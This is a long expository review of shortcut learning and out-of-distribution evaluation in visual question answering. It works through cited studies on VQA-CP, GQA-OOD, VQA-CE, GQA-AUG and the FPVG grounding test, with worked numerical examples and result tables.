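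A loss of accuracy after a shift therefore doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) imitated a camera glitch by adding a line to one colour channel of every picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The line was the same for every kind, so it gave no clue to the answer. When they made it brighter in the test, a standard image network still lost at least 27 per cent in accuracy. A network with good grounding might have ignored the line, but the loss didn't come from a misleading cue.

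### When the evidence is not good enough

Sometimes a model is most accurate when it follows the cue. Suppose 95 per cent of bananas are yellow and the rest green, and a poor camera swaps the two colours in 10 per cent of photographs. Out of 1,000 bananas, 45 green ones will look green (90 per cent of 50), and so will 95 yellow ones (10 per cent of 950). A banana that looks green in a photograph therefore has a 45/140 chance of being green, about 32 per cent, so the best answer is still "yellow".

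Suppose 95 per cent of bananas are yellow and a camera shows the right colour 90 per cent of the time. Always answering "yellow" gives 95 per cent accuracy, and trusting the picture gives 90. Where half the bananas are green, always answering "yellow" gives 50 per cent, and trusting the picture still gives 90. With a camera that is right 99 per cent of the time, a banana that looks green probably is green, and trusting the picture is more accurate in both places.

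In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call the poor-camera kind of failure structural. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. A surgeon may know things that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate network on such data has to use the ink. It will fail on patients whom no surgeon has marked yet. Training for accuracy on more data of the same kind can't fix this, because the ink carries extra information in that data.

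### Models that tie on familiar data

Most visual questions, though, can be answered from a decent photograph. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this is common in perception, and that many failures there have a different cause, which they call underspecification. Training can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data, and that data gives no basis for preferring the one that answers for the right reasons.

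Two models can have the same error on familiar data but different errors after a shift. On familiar data, where 5 per cent of questions are misleading, the error formula gives model A an error of 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 7 per cent. A third invented model, C, errs on 6.6 per cent of ordinary questions and 14.6 per cent of misleading ones, so its error is also 7 per cent. If half the questions are misleading, A's error rises to 25 per cent and C's to 10.6 per cent.

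D'Amour and colleagues show the same thing in an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, the growth rate of infections depends on the difference between how easily the disease spreads and how quickly people stop being infectious. Many pairs of values give the same difference, and so fit the early case counts equally well, but they can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returns different pairs depending on the arbitrary value it starts from.

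They also analysed a simple network whose first layer is random and never trained. Two such networks with different random layers have nearly the same error on familiar data. Yet for either one, some small change, applied equally to every input, triples its error and barely affects the other's. This is a worst case, because they chose the change to hurt one particular network. In a less contrived test from genetics, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from interchangeable genetic markers. These performed about equally well on British patients but differed widely on others, and their ranking in the first group only weakly predicted their ranking in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

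So when models tie on overall accuracy, the theory predicts that wrong reasons will matter, but that overall accuracy won't show which models have them. Someone who already suspects the cue can sometimes find out from existing data, by checking the questions where the cue misleads. It misleads on about 50 of 1,000 familiar questions, and A gets about 22 of those wrong while C gets 7. D'Amour and colleagues list this kind of subgroup breakdown as one of three "stress tests", along with testing on shifted data and comparing matched versions of the same input.

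### Why a model learns a cue it does not need

Underspecification explains why a model may end up with the wrong reason, but not why models so often do, even when the right evidence is sufficient and simple. Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, would still give weight to the cue in tasks made as easy as they could make them. In these tasks, the proper features always determine the label, and their distribution doesn't change. The cue has only two values and, for a given label, is independent of the proper features.

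They found two mechanisms, the first of which is geometric. It applies to a classifier that separates the training examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. They observed that separating more examples by their proper features takes larger weights, and they suspect this is because a bigger set contains more odd cases. If the cue agrees with the label on most examples, the classifier can use the cue for that majority and the proper features only for the few exceptions, which takes smaller weights overall.

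Let ρ be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to separate everything, both without the cue. If the cue has the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1

With ρ = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Flipping the cue then changes the classifier's score by at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. When ρ is close to 1, the upper limit on w is close to 0 and the classifier hardly uses the cue. The more often the cue agrees with the label in training, the smaller ρ becomes.

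The second mechanism comes from training in small steps. At the start all examples count about equally, so if the cue agrees with the label on a proportion p of them, each early step raises the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. That is 0 for a cue that does no better than chance and 0.8 for one that agrees 90 per cent of the time. Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the classifier improves. The cue's share in the score shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

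To isolate this second effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a set of images in which the cue agreed with the label exactly half the time. They duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information and left the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged set were still more vulnerable when the cue changed.

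For VQA, this suggests that a model can learn a language prior just because green bananas are rare, even if every training photograph shows the banana's colour clearly. It also suggests that reliance on the prior is a matter of degree. The proofs cover only linear classifiers on easy tasks, where they also show that a classifier doesn't rely on the cue if neither mechanism is present. The researchers expect many other kinds of failure in real tasks and deep networks, and extending the result to a VLM trained on much of the web is guesswork.

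### Using an unreliable cue safely

All this might suggest that a model should ignore unreliable cues altogether. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues against that. A cue whose meaning changes from place to place may be very informative in each place, and the trouble comes from using it in the same way everywhere. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which a model can learn how to use the cue in a new place without any labelled examples from there:

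- The model also has stable evidence, whose relation to the answer is the same everywhere.
- This evidence is at least somewhat informative in the new place.
- Once the answer is known, the stable evidence and the cue carry no further information about each other.

The model also needs plenty of unlabelled data from the new place. Suppose a model reads a banana's colour correctly from the picture 75 per cent of the time, whether the banana is yellow or green. In a new café, it reads "yellow" in 30 per cent of the photographs with a checked tablecloth. If y is the true share of yellow bananas in those photographs, then 0.75y + 0.25(1 − y) = 0.30, so y = 0.10. The model has learned from its own error-prone readings that 90 per cent of the bananas pictured with a checked tablecloth are green, and it can now use the tablecloth to correct those readings.

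The researchers ran a test with almost the same numbers. The stable feature was right 75 per cent of the time, while the cue was right 95 and 70 per cent of the time in the two training sets but only 10 per cent in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way followed the cue and scored 9.9 per cent. A method restricted to stable features scored 74.9 per cent, and the new method, which adapts to the cue, scored 89.2, close to the best possible 90. The gains were much smaller on real pictures. When sketches were the unfamiliar type of picture, for example, adapting to the cue raised accuracy from 69.7 to 71.8 per cent.

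The third condition could easily fail in VQA. If warm kitchen light makes all bananas look yellower, the setting and the visible colour are related even among green bananas. The method did well in one artificial test that broke this condition, and the researchers aren't sure why. They think the greatest practical obstacle may be the need for a stable predictor with accurate probabilities. The method also learns from a batch of images from the new setting, but someone asking a VLM about a single photograph doesn't supply a batch.

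### What the right reason guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues contrast shortcuts with the "intended solution", the rule the task's designers had in mind. They admit that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, and that nobody can write it down for complex tasks.

Reich and Schultz tried to be more exact for VQA. They state the intended solution as a rule of logic:

correct answer → good grounding and good reasoning

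In an ideal test, every correct answer is well grounded, but a well-grounded answer can still be wrong. On a changing-priors split of questions for which people had marked the relevant regions, 26.6 per cent of UpDn's answers had good grounding as measured by FPVG. More than half of those were wrong (14.7 per cent of all answers, against 11.8 that were right). So better grounding may not improve accuracy after a shift, and accuracy can improve for other reasons.

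The choice of test also matters. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shifted tests that have a clear intended solution and on which most current models struggle. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it favours shifts that lower accuracy, so the average drop on such tests probably overstates the drop from an ordinary change of data. Reich and Schultz's rule holds only if no shortcut can succeed on the test. If a cue misleads on a third of the questions, a model that always follows it is still right on the other two thirds.

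## Do the standard shift tests require the right reasons?

VQA researchers have mostly judged a model's reasons by its accuracy on a few shifted tests. This works only if a model with bad reasons cannot do well on them. Each test makes at least one shortcut fail, but other shortcuts still work on the established tests. On one of these, a program that is given no image beats trained models on yes/no questions. The scores come from models of about 2016 to 2022 and are weak evidence about current systems.

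### Changing the common answers

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP, the changing-priors split, in 2018 by reshuffling existing questions. They grouped questions that start with the same few words and have the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog goes into another. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. A model that learns to answer "white" to questions starting with "What color is the" will therefore almost always be wrong when it gives that answer to such questions in the test set. Most of the test answers still appear in training. In the second version of the dataset, the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.7 per cent of the test answers. The word "black" has usually appeared in training, but as the answer to questions that start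 differently.

The rearranged split makes the shortcut it targets much less accurate. Always giving the most common training answer for a question's first words scored 32.1 per cent on the ordinary split and 8.8 per cent on the rearranged one. The second score would be zero if the people who supplied the answers never disagreed. A network that received only the question fell from 43.0 to 16.0 per cent. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition, a model that also used images, fell from 59.7 to 36.3 per cent.

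But the split replaces one regularity with another. If "no" is the usual training answer to questions that begin "Is the person", then "yes" is the usual test answer. The opening words of a yes/no question are therefore just as useful for predicting the answer, provided that somebody knows to reverse the usual training answer.

### Guessing backwards

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) reviewed the methods others had proposed for VQA-CP and found three common problems. Most methods relied in some way on knowing how the split was made, for example by pushing the model away from common training answers. For most methods, researchers also used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP has no validation set. And to show that a method did no harm on familiar data, researchers usually retrained the model on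 the ordinary dataset, where answers are more balanced, so the accuracy they reported on familiar data came from a different model.

To show how much the first habit can yield, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that favours answers that were rare in training. It counts how often each answer followed a question's first words in the training data, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. If 80 of 100 training answers were "no" and 20 were "yes", the weights are 1/80 and 1/20, so the program outputs "yes" four times out of five. They also took an ordinary UpDn model and discarded its top-scoring answer. A third method trained UpDn on extra copies of the questions paired with random images, and lowered the correct answer's score on those copies.

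The table compares these with Learned-Mixin+H, a published method that did well on VQA-CP. During training, Learned-Mixin adds guesses based on the question alone to the model's output, so training rewards the model less for learning to make those guesses itself. It removes the guesses at test time.

| Method | Yes/no, shifted | Number, shifted | Other, shifted | All, shifted | All, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
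| UpDn | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Backwards guessing, no image | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.02 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| UpDn, favourite answer forbidden | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| UpDn with random images, strong setting | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | not reported |

On yes/no and number questions, backwards guessing beat every published method that Teney and colleagues listed. It got almost none of the remaining questions right, because they have too many possible answers for it to work. The random-image method had the best overall score in the table, but it lowered the score on familiar data by ten points. The usual check, which retrains the model on the ordinary dataset, would have hidden most of that drop, because the loss there was less than three points.

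Learned-Mixin+H scored about 30 points higher than Teney and colleagues' plain UpDn on yes/no questions, but only three points higher on "other" questions, where naive tricks don't help. That smaller gain may still be real. With a weaker setting, the random-image method gained two points on "other" questions and lost about two on familiar questions of that type, and Teney and colleagues thought this suggested somewhat better generalisation. They recommended that researchers keep using VQA-CP, concentrate on "other" questions, and test the same trained model on familiar questions held out from its training set.

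The accuracy drops reported in 2018 still count as evidence, because those models were not designed for the VQA-CP split. But later gains in VQA-CP scores are only weak evidence that models answer for better reasons.

### Rare answers, with the training data left alone

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, tried to avoid an artificial reversal. Their test, GQA-OOD, keeps the GQA training set with its natural tendencies and changes only which questions count in the evaluation. GQA sorts its questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of roses. The researchers scored how evenly the answers in each group are spread, with 1 meaning that all answers are equally common, and kept the groups that scored below 0.9. Within those groups, they called an answer rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often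 as the group's average answer.

Suppose a group has 100 questions about the colour of bananas, with 75 answers "yellow", 15 "green" and 10 "brown". Its evenness score is about 0.67, so the test keeps the group. The average answer occurs 33 times, which puts the limit for rare answers at 40, so "green" and "brown" both count as rare. The test then reports accuracy separately for the common answers (the "head") and the rare ones (the "tail").

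LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, scored 57.7 per cent on the head and 49.8 per cent on the tail. The gap grew as the researchers narrowed the tail, and on the rarest answers the models scored about 30 points below their overall accuracy. One exception was a transformer that received GQA's object annotations instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare an answer was. Some of the other models' apparent bias towards common answers may therefore have been a reasonable response to poor object detection, as with the poor camera in the previous section.

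Here, adding Learned-Mixin to UpDn lowered tail accuracy from 42.1 to 32.2 per cent and head accuracy from 49.1 to 35.9. Two other methods for reducing bias also lowered both. The comparison with VQA-CP isn't exact, because Kervadec and colleagues left out the extra penalty (the "+H") after getting better results on GQA without it. Still, a method that had really taught UpDn to use the image should not have lowered its accuracy on rare answers by ten points. These methods narrowed the gap between head and tail by making the model worse at common answers, so anyone judging by the gap alone would have mistaken the result for progress.

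GQA-OOD penalises a model for giving the most common answer in a narrow context. For lack of a better measure, Kervadec and colleagues treated a correct rare answer as a sign of reasoning if the model also rarely gave that answer. But a network that never received the image correctly answered 24.0 per cent of the questions in the tail, where answers are rare, so a correct rare answer does not by itself show that a model had good reasons.

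### Rules made of words and objects

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD both address answers that a model can guess from the question alone. A model can look at the image and still take a shortcut. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for such shortcuts automatically. They reduced every training example in the second VQA dataset to a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. They then used a standard algorithm to find frequent combinations and turned each into a rule of the form "if these words and objects are present, give this answer". They discarded rules that were right less than 30 per cent of the time.

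About 1.12 million rules were left, and roughly 90 per cent of them combined words with objects. One rule gives the answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right on 98 per cent of the 667 training examples it applied to, and on 99 per cent of 291 new ones. It fails on a photograph that contains a racket but comes with a question about which sport the field in the background is for. The correct answer is soccer, but both UpDn and ViLBERT, a pretrained transformer, answered "tennis".

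VQA-CE, for "counterexamples", consists of the validation questions that these rules get wrong. It can be used to test models trained on the ordinary dataset without retraining them. Dancette and colleagues found that existing models were much less accurate on the counterexamples, and that most methods for reducing bias did not help there and often lowered overall accuracy.

Lower accuracy on counterexamples doesn't by itself prove that the models used the rules, because questions that a million simple rules all get wrong are probably harder in other ways too. For example, answering a question about the sport in the background requires looking more carefully than answering one about a racket in somebody's hand. Stronger evidence is that the models' answers closely followed those of several rules, including where the rules were wrong.

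The racket is another case of a bad inference from real visual evidence. It is arguably the right object to use when the question is which sport somebody is playing, so the answer could well pass a test of grounding. The shortcut is to answer "tennis" whatever the question asks about the racket.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a test for nine types of shortcut at once. Their dataset, VQA-VS, labels each example with the question's first words, the most telling other word in the question, the most telling object in the image, and various pairs and triples of these. "Most telling" means the highest mutual information with the answer:

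log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K) ]

where f(w) is the number of examples with the word w, f(a) the number with the answer a, f(w, a) the number with both, and K the number of all examples. The denominator is the number of joint occurrences one would expect by chance. Suppose that among 1,000 examples "banana" occurs in 20 questions and "yellow" is the answer to 50. Chance would give one example with both. If there are 15, the score is log 15, and "banana" will probably be the word that the example gets as its label.

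For each of the nine types, Si and colleagues then grouped questions with the same label and picked out the rare answers, using the same rules as GQA-OOD. The training set keeps its natural proportions, and an ordinary test set is included for comparison. Researchers are supposed to choose their settings using only familiar data. Learned-Mixin+H raised UpDn's accuracy on only a few of the nine sets.

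On each of the nine sets, one shortcut fails, but others may still work. Si and colleagues give the example that "black" or "white" is the right answer to most questions that begin "what color", while the word "banana" points to "yellow". A question about a yellow banana could therefore be a rare case for a model that relies on the first words, yet very easy for one that relies on the keyword. A good score on one set therefore means little, and Si and colleagues want to see a model improve on all nine together before anyone credits it with the intended solution. Even that improvement would leave untested any shortcuts that nobody thought of or could count.

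### Another dataset altogether

A more natural test is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, did this with two pretrained transformers, ViLBERT and ALBEF, and four datasets. In every case, the model was less accurate than one trained on the target dataset. The smallest loss was 5.3 points, and the largest losses were on VizWiz, which contains photographs and spoken questions from people with impaired sight.

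Nobody designs the shift here, so nobody can exploit knowledge of its design. The price is that almost anything can cause the loss. Agrawal and colleagues went through failures by hand and did find shortcuts. A model trained on one dataset often said "2" where the right answer in another was "1", and a model asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection sometimes said "helmet" when he wore nothing of the kind. They found much else besides:

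- **Wording.** Questions about chairs in one dataset mostly ask what somebody is sitting on, and in another they ask "What kind of furniture is…?" ViLBERT's accuracy on the answer "chair" fell from 48 to 38 per cent between the two.
- **The list of answers.** A classifier restricted to the common answers of the second VQA dataset could not have scored more than 43.6 per cent on VizWiz even with perfect judgement.
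- **Scoring.** Human raters, who could accept "table" for "on table", gave the models up to 33.5 points more than exact matching did, and mostly helped them more on unfamiliar datasets. A gap remained.

A classifier fails when the correct answer is not in its vocabulary, however good its reasons are. The type of image also seems to matter a great deal. In *CrossVQA*, Akula, Changpinyo and colleagues (2021) trained a system to write questions and answers in the style of a given dataset. They used it to pair VizWiz-style questions with the cleaner photographs of VQA v2, and VQA v2-style questions with VizWiz photographs, and human annotators checked the results. Models lost up to 40 points when the type of image changed, and less when the type of question changed. Blurred photographs can hurt a model that relies on the image more than they hurt one that guesses, so a loss across datasets is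 a poor guide to which model had the right reasons.

### What a test would have to look like

All these tests use accuracy as a stand-in for reasons. Reich and Schultz asked what the results would look like if a test did require the right reasons. They start from the rule quoted at the end of the previous section, that a correct answer implies both good grounding and good reasoning. Grounding, reasoning and the answer can each be good or bad, which makes eight combinations. The rule allows all four combinations with a wrong answer, but only one with a correct answer, where grounding and reasoning are both good.

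FPVG, the yes-or-no test of grounding, can't observe reasoning. But it can show whether the model used the relevant objects, and that is enough to derive three consequences for an ideal test:

1. No correct answer is badly grounded.
2. Accuracy therefore equals the share of answers that are correct and well grounded.
3. Accuracy can't exceed the share of well-grounded answers, since that share also includes the well-grounded wrong ones.

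Reich and Schultz expect small violations in practice. They trained UpDn and a reduced version of LXMERT five times each for several shifted tests and averaged the results. One test was GQA-CP-large, which Ying and colleagues made by rearranging GQA in the style of VQA-CP.

| Shifted test | Model | Accuracy | Correct and well grounded | Correct but badly grounded | All well-grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
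| GQA-CP-large | UpDn | 44.6% | 14.9% | 29.7% | 23.5% |
| GQA-CP-large | LXMERT | 53.5% | 17.3% | 36.2% | 23.7% |
| GQA-OOD | UpDn | 43.7% | 15.8% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| GQA-OOD | LXMERT | 47.1% | 16.1% | 31.0% | 25.1% |

The violations are sizeable. On GQA-CP-large, 29.7 of UpDn's 44.6 points of accuracy came from badly grounded answers. That is two thirds of its correct answers, only slightly less than the seven in ten on familiar data. Its accuracy was also nearly twice its share of well-grounded answers. VQA-CP shows the same pattern, but its categories can't be added up in this way because its accuracy measure gives partial marks for answers that only one or two people gave, while FPVG counts them as fully correct.

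Reich and Schultz offer this as the reason why earlier studies had found such an unpredictable relation between grounding and accuracy on shifted tests.

### Does FPVG support that conclusion?

The argument relies on FPVG to identify bad grounding, and FPVG is sometimes wrong, as the yellow banana example showed. A correct answer can fail FPVG in two ways, and one is stronger evidence against a shifted test than the other.

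A model that gives the same answer from the irrelevant objects alone may still have used the relevant ones when they were present, so the label can be unfair to the model. But Reich and Schultz are judging the test, and a question does not require the relevant objects if a model can find the right answer without them. The main exception is a gap in the annotations, as when the footballer's teammates wear shirts of the same colour but are not marked as relevant.

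An answer that changes when the model gets only the relevant objects is weaker evidence, because an input with so few boxes is unusual. The published figures don't divide the 29.7 points between the two cases. But in Reich and colleagues' test of UpDn on familiar GQA questions, most of the answers that failed FPVG stayed the same without the relevant objects.

Yes/no questions raise another difficulty. Random guessing gets half of them right without any grounding, so no test that includes them can bring badly grounded correct answers near zero. Reich and Schultz also report results for GQA's open questions alone. On those, UpDn scored 34.9 per cent on GQA-CP-large, of which 18.8 points were badly grounded. That is a little over half of its correct answers, compared with two thirds when yes/no questions are included. Guessing between two options therefore accounts for some of the violation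 but not most of it. I trust the lower figure more, and it is enough to conclude that GQA-CP-large does not require the right reasons.

### Editing the object so that the answer changes

Reich and Schultz then built GQA-AUG, a test meant to satisfy the three consequences. They started from about 16,000 open GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object in the image, such as "cat". For each question, they took up to ten other names from the same category, such as "dog" or "bird", and made a new example for each, with the same question and the new name as the correct answer. They then edited the model's description of the image to match. This gave 156,000 edited examples.

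The edit is possible because the models in this experiment receive a list of up to 100 detected objects rather than pixels. Each object is described by numbers that stand for its name, attributes and position. Turning a cat into a dog means replacing the numbers for "cat" with those for "dog", usually in several overlapping boxes. The sofa and the wording of the question are unchanged and still suggest a cat. A model that can only narrow the answer down to an animal will rarely pick the right one.

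| Model | Original questions | Edited questions | Edited: correct and well grounded | Edited: correct but badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| LXMERT | 42.0% | 13.8% | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| MMN | 43.1% | 21.1% | 16.9% | 4.1% |
| MAC | 40.4% | 15.8% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| VLR | 39.1% | 81.2% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

MMN and MAC are also trained models, and VLR is the symbolic system that looks up its answers by fixed rules. All five were about equally accurate on the original questions. The four trained models lost close to half of their accuracy or more on the edited questions, while VLR's accuracy doubled.

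Badly grounded correct answers make up at most 6 per cent of the edited questions, and Reich and Schultz conclude that GQA-AUG comes much closer to requiring good grounding than the older tests. It does, but the low figures make it look closer than it is, because a model that gets 14 per cent right can't have many badly grounded correct answers. As a share of correct answers, the badly grounded ones are 23 per cent for UpDn, 35 per cent for LXMERT and 38 per cent for MAC, but 5 per cent for VLR.

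A change of data doesn't normally double a model's accuracy. VLR's probably rose that much because the edit also corrects the input. On the original questions, 21 per cent of VLR's answers were well grounded but wrong, as one would expect if the detector had often given the right object the wrong name. The edit makes the name and the correct answer agree by design, and that share fell to 1.5 per cent. The edited questions are therefore easier for any model that reads the object's name, which makes it more striking that the trained models did worse on them.

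Shortcuts may not be the only cause of those losses. More than half of UpDn's well-grounded answers on the edited questions were wrong, so it often responded to the edited objects without naming them correctly. Reich and Schultz interpret this as poor reasoning. It could also be a reaction to odd input, because the edit leaves some relevant objects unchanged in nearly two thirds of the questions, and a trained network may never have been trained on such a mixture. VLR's rules involve no training on images, so unfamiliar combinations can't disrupt them in the same way. VLR therefore differs from the other models partly because it uses rules where they use learning.

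The test also covers only the names of objects, not colours, counts or yes/no questions. It changes symbols, whereas a real shift would change photographs. A model that receives pixels would have to recognise the dog first, and the edges or lighting in an edited photograph might reveal the edit.

Even a perfect version of GQA-AUG could not show whether models that answer for the wrong reasons generalise worse across distribution shifts in general. Reich and Schultz chose the edits so that guessing from the surroundings fails. In most new collections of photographs, the animal on the sofa will still usually be a cat or a dog, so we would need to measure separately how much accuracy a guessing model loses there.

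## Within one model, do badly grounded answers fail more often after a shift?

In the most direct test so far, Reich and colleagues used FPVG to label the answers of six models as well or badly grounded, on both familiar and shifted questions. In all five trained models, accuracy fell further after the shift among the badly grounded answers. It is less clear how much of this extra drop was due to wrong reasons, because nearly all of it came from one kind of answer, and the design of the test would produce some of it even in a model that always used the right evidence.

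### Six models on GQA-101k

The questions came from GQA-101k, a part of GQA that Ying and colleagues rearranged to change which answers were common. They grouped questions by their opening words and split each group at random, with 80 per cent on one side and 20 per cent on the other. The shift should be milder than in VQA-CP, which moved whole groups. One side supplied 101,000 training questions and 20,000 familiar test questions, and the other supplied 20,000 shifted test questions.

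Reich and colleagues trained five of the six models five times each, from different random starting points, and reported the median results. These were UpDn, two versions of UpDn with extra training on which objects are relevant (HINT and VisFIS), MAC, which examines the image in several steps, and MMN, a transformer that works through each question as a small program. The sixth, the symbolic system VLR, gives the same answers on every run.

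They reported the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A ratio of r corresponds to an accuracy of r/(1 + r), which for UpDn gives

well grounded: 1.35/2.35 = 57.4% on familiar questions, 0.77/1.77 = 43.5% on shifted ones

badly grounded: 1.11/2.11 = 52.6% on familiar questions, 0.43/1.43 = 30.1% on shifted ones

The well-grounded answers lost about 14 points, and the badly grounded ones lost between 22 and 23. The table below shows the same conversion for all six models. Its last column is the difference between the two losses.

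| Model | Well grounded, familiar | Well grounded, shifted | Badly grounded, familiar | Badly grounded, shifted | Extra loss if badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57.4% | 43.5% | 52.6% | 30.1% | 9 points |
| UpDn with HINT | 57.6% | 45.9% | 52.6% | 30.1% | 11 points |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 58.3% | 45.7% | 55.2% | 32.0% | 11 points |
| MAC | 59.0% | 43.5% | 53.7% | 31.0% | 7 points |
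| MMN | 65.6% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 5 points |
| VLR | 65.6% | 67.9% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3 points |

These conversions are a little rough. Weighted by the share of answers in each group, they come out one to three points above the overall accuracies that Reich and colleagues report, so VLR's three-point difference means little. The gaps for the trained models are more reliable. UpDn's badly grounded answers were five points less accurate than its well-grounded ones before the shift and 13 points less accurate after it, and its ratios after the shift varied by at most 0.05 across repeated training runs. However, three of the five trained models are versions of UpDn, so the five results amount to closer to three independent confirmations.

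Well-grounded answers also lost about 14 points of accuracy. UpDn's overall accuracy fell by about 21 points, from 51.4 to 30.8 per cent, and about 81 per cent of its answers on the shifted data were badly grounded. If the badly grounded answers had lost no more than the well-grounded ones, the overall loss would also have been about 14 points. On this estimate, the extra failures of badly grounded answers account for a third of the overall loss. Some of the remainder may come from bad reasoning about the right objects, which FPVG doesn't detect.

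Bad grounding does not always make a model less accurate after a shift. More than 60 per cent of VLR's answers failed FPVG, yet these were about as accurate on shifted questions as on familiar ones. Reich and colleagues say this is because VLR is almost insensitive to the links between questions and answers in the training data. It looks up answers by fixed rules, so if it uses the wrong object, it tends to make the same kind of mistake in either test. The other five models had learned which answers are common, and the shift changed how common those answers were.

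### Which badly grounded answers failed

An answer can fail either of FPVG's two checks. Reich and colleagues don't report the two kinds of failure separately, but subtracting their main results from their results without the run on irrelevant objects gives approximate figures.

When UpDn was given only the relevant objects, it kept its answer on 77.6 of every 100 familiar questions, and 48.0 of those answers (61.8 per cent) were correct. Of the 77.6, 17.5 were well grounded, and 10.1 of those were correct. The other 60.1 stayed the same in all three runs, and 37.9 of them (63 per cent) were correct. The table gives accuracy on familiar and then on shifted questions.

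| Model | Well grounded | Same answer in all three runs | Answer changed with only the relevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57% → 44% | 63% → 35% | 26% → 18% |
| MMN | 66% → 55% | 71% → 47% | 32% → 25% |
| VLR | 66% → 68% | 68% → 68% | 20% → 19% |

UpDn's unchanging answers were its most accurate group on familiar questions, but their accuracy fell by 28 points after the shift, twice as much as that of the well-grounded answers. Accuracy fell by only 8 points for the answers in the last column, which depended on irrelevant objects or at least changed when those objects disappeared. Fewer of these answers were correct to begin with, but the proportion lost was also smaller, at 30 per cent, than the 45 per cent for unchanging answers, and not far from the 24 per cent for well-grounded answers.

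This explains why Reich and colleagues' result reversed when they left out the run on irrelevant objects. Without that run, the unchanging answers count as well grounded, so their large losses count against the well-grounded group. This also narrows the finding, because the experiment gives some evidence that answers that stay the same without the relevant objects fail more often after a shift, but hardly any that answers based on the wrong part of the image do.

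### A gap without a wrong reason

Even the unchanging answers are hard to interpret, for a reason that Reich and colleagues don't discuss. FPVG counts any answer that matches the model's default guess as badly grounded, as with the yellow banana, and a changing-priors split makes default guesses wrong more often. Badly grounded answers can therefore lose accuracy just because of how FPVG and the split are defined.

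In an invented example, a model always bases its answer on the banana when there is one, reads its colour correctly in 90 per cent of photographs, and answers "yellow" when the banana is missing. FPVG then labels every "yellow" answer as badly grounded and every "green" answer as well grounded. The familiar test has 80 yellow bananas and 20 green, and the shifted test has 20 yellow and 80 green.

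| Answers | Familiar test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow", badly grounded according to FPVG | 72 of 74 correct (97%) | 18 of 26 correct (69%) |
| "Green", well grounded according to FPVG | 18 of 26 correct (69%) | 72 of 74 correct (97%) |
| All | 90 of 100 correct | 90 of 100 correct |

Accuracy falls by 28 points for the badly grounded answers and rises by 28 for the well-grounded ones, although the model uses the banana every time and its overall accuracy is unchanged.

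This can't fully explain the real results. UpDn's overall accuracy fell sharply, and its well-grounded answers became less accurate, whereas in the example they improve. The trained models very probably did rely on answer frequencies, but some unknown part of the extra loss in the first table would have occurred even if they hadn't. VLR doesn't help to separate the two explanations because it never learned the answer frequencies, so it neither relies on them nor has a default guess that follows the training data.

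### Plausible explanations and correct answers

Ying and colleagues used a measure that is less prone to this problem because it tracks the probability of an answer. The banana can raise the probability of "yellow" even when "yellow" is also the default guess. They tested UpDn models on artificial pictures of simple shapes. For each prediction, they ranked the objects by their influence on the answer and scored the ranking for plausibility (whether it matched the objects marked as relevant) and faithfulness (whether those objects really influenced the model).

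They then fitted curves to 4 million predictions to estimate how the chance of a correct answer depends on plausibility. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance rose from about 12.5 per cent for the least plausible to about 90 per cent for the most plausible. Among the least faithful explanations, plausibility made almost no difference. By one of the two measures, an explanation counted as most faithful if keeping only the top-ranked objects lowered the model's confidence by no more than about one percentage point, which was true of 53 per cent of predictions.

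This makes sense, since an unfaithful explanation doesn't show what the model used to reach its answer. In models whose explanations were implausible on average, about half of the least plausible explanations also had the worst faithfulness scores. Ying and colleagues note that answers with such explanations were still often correct.

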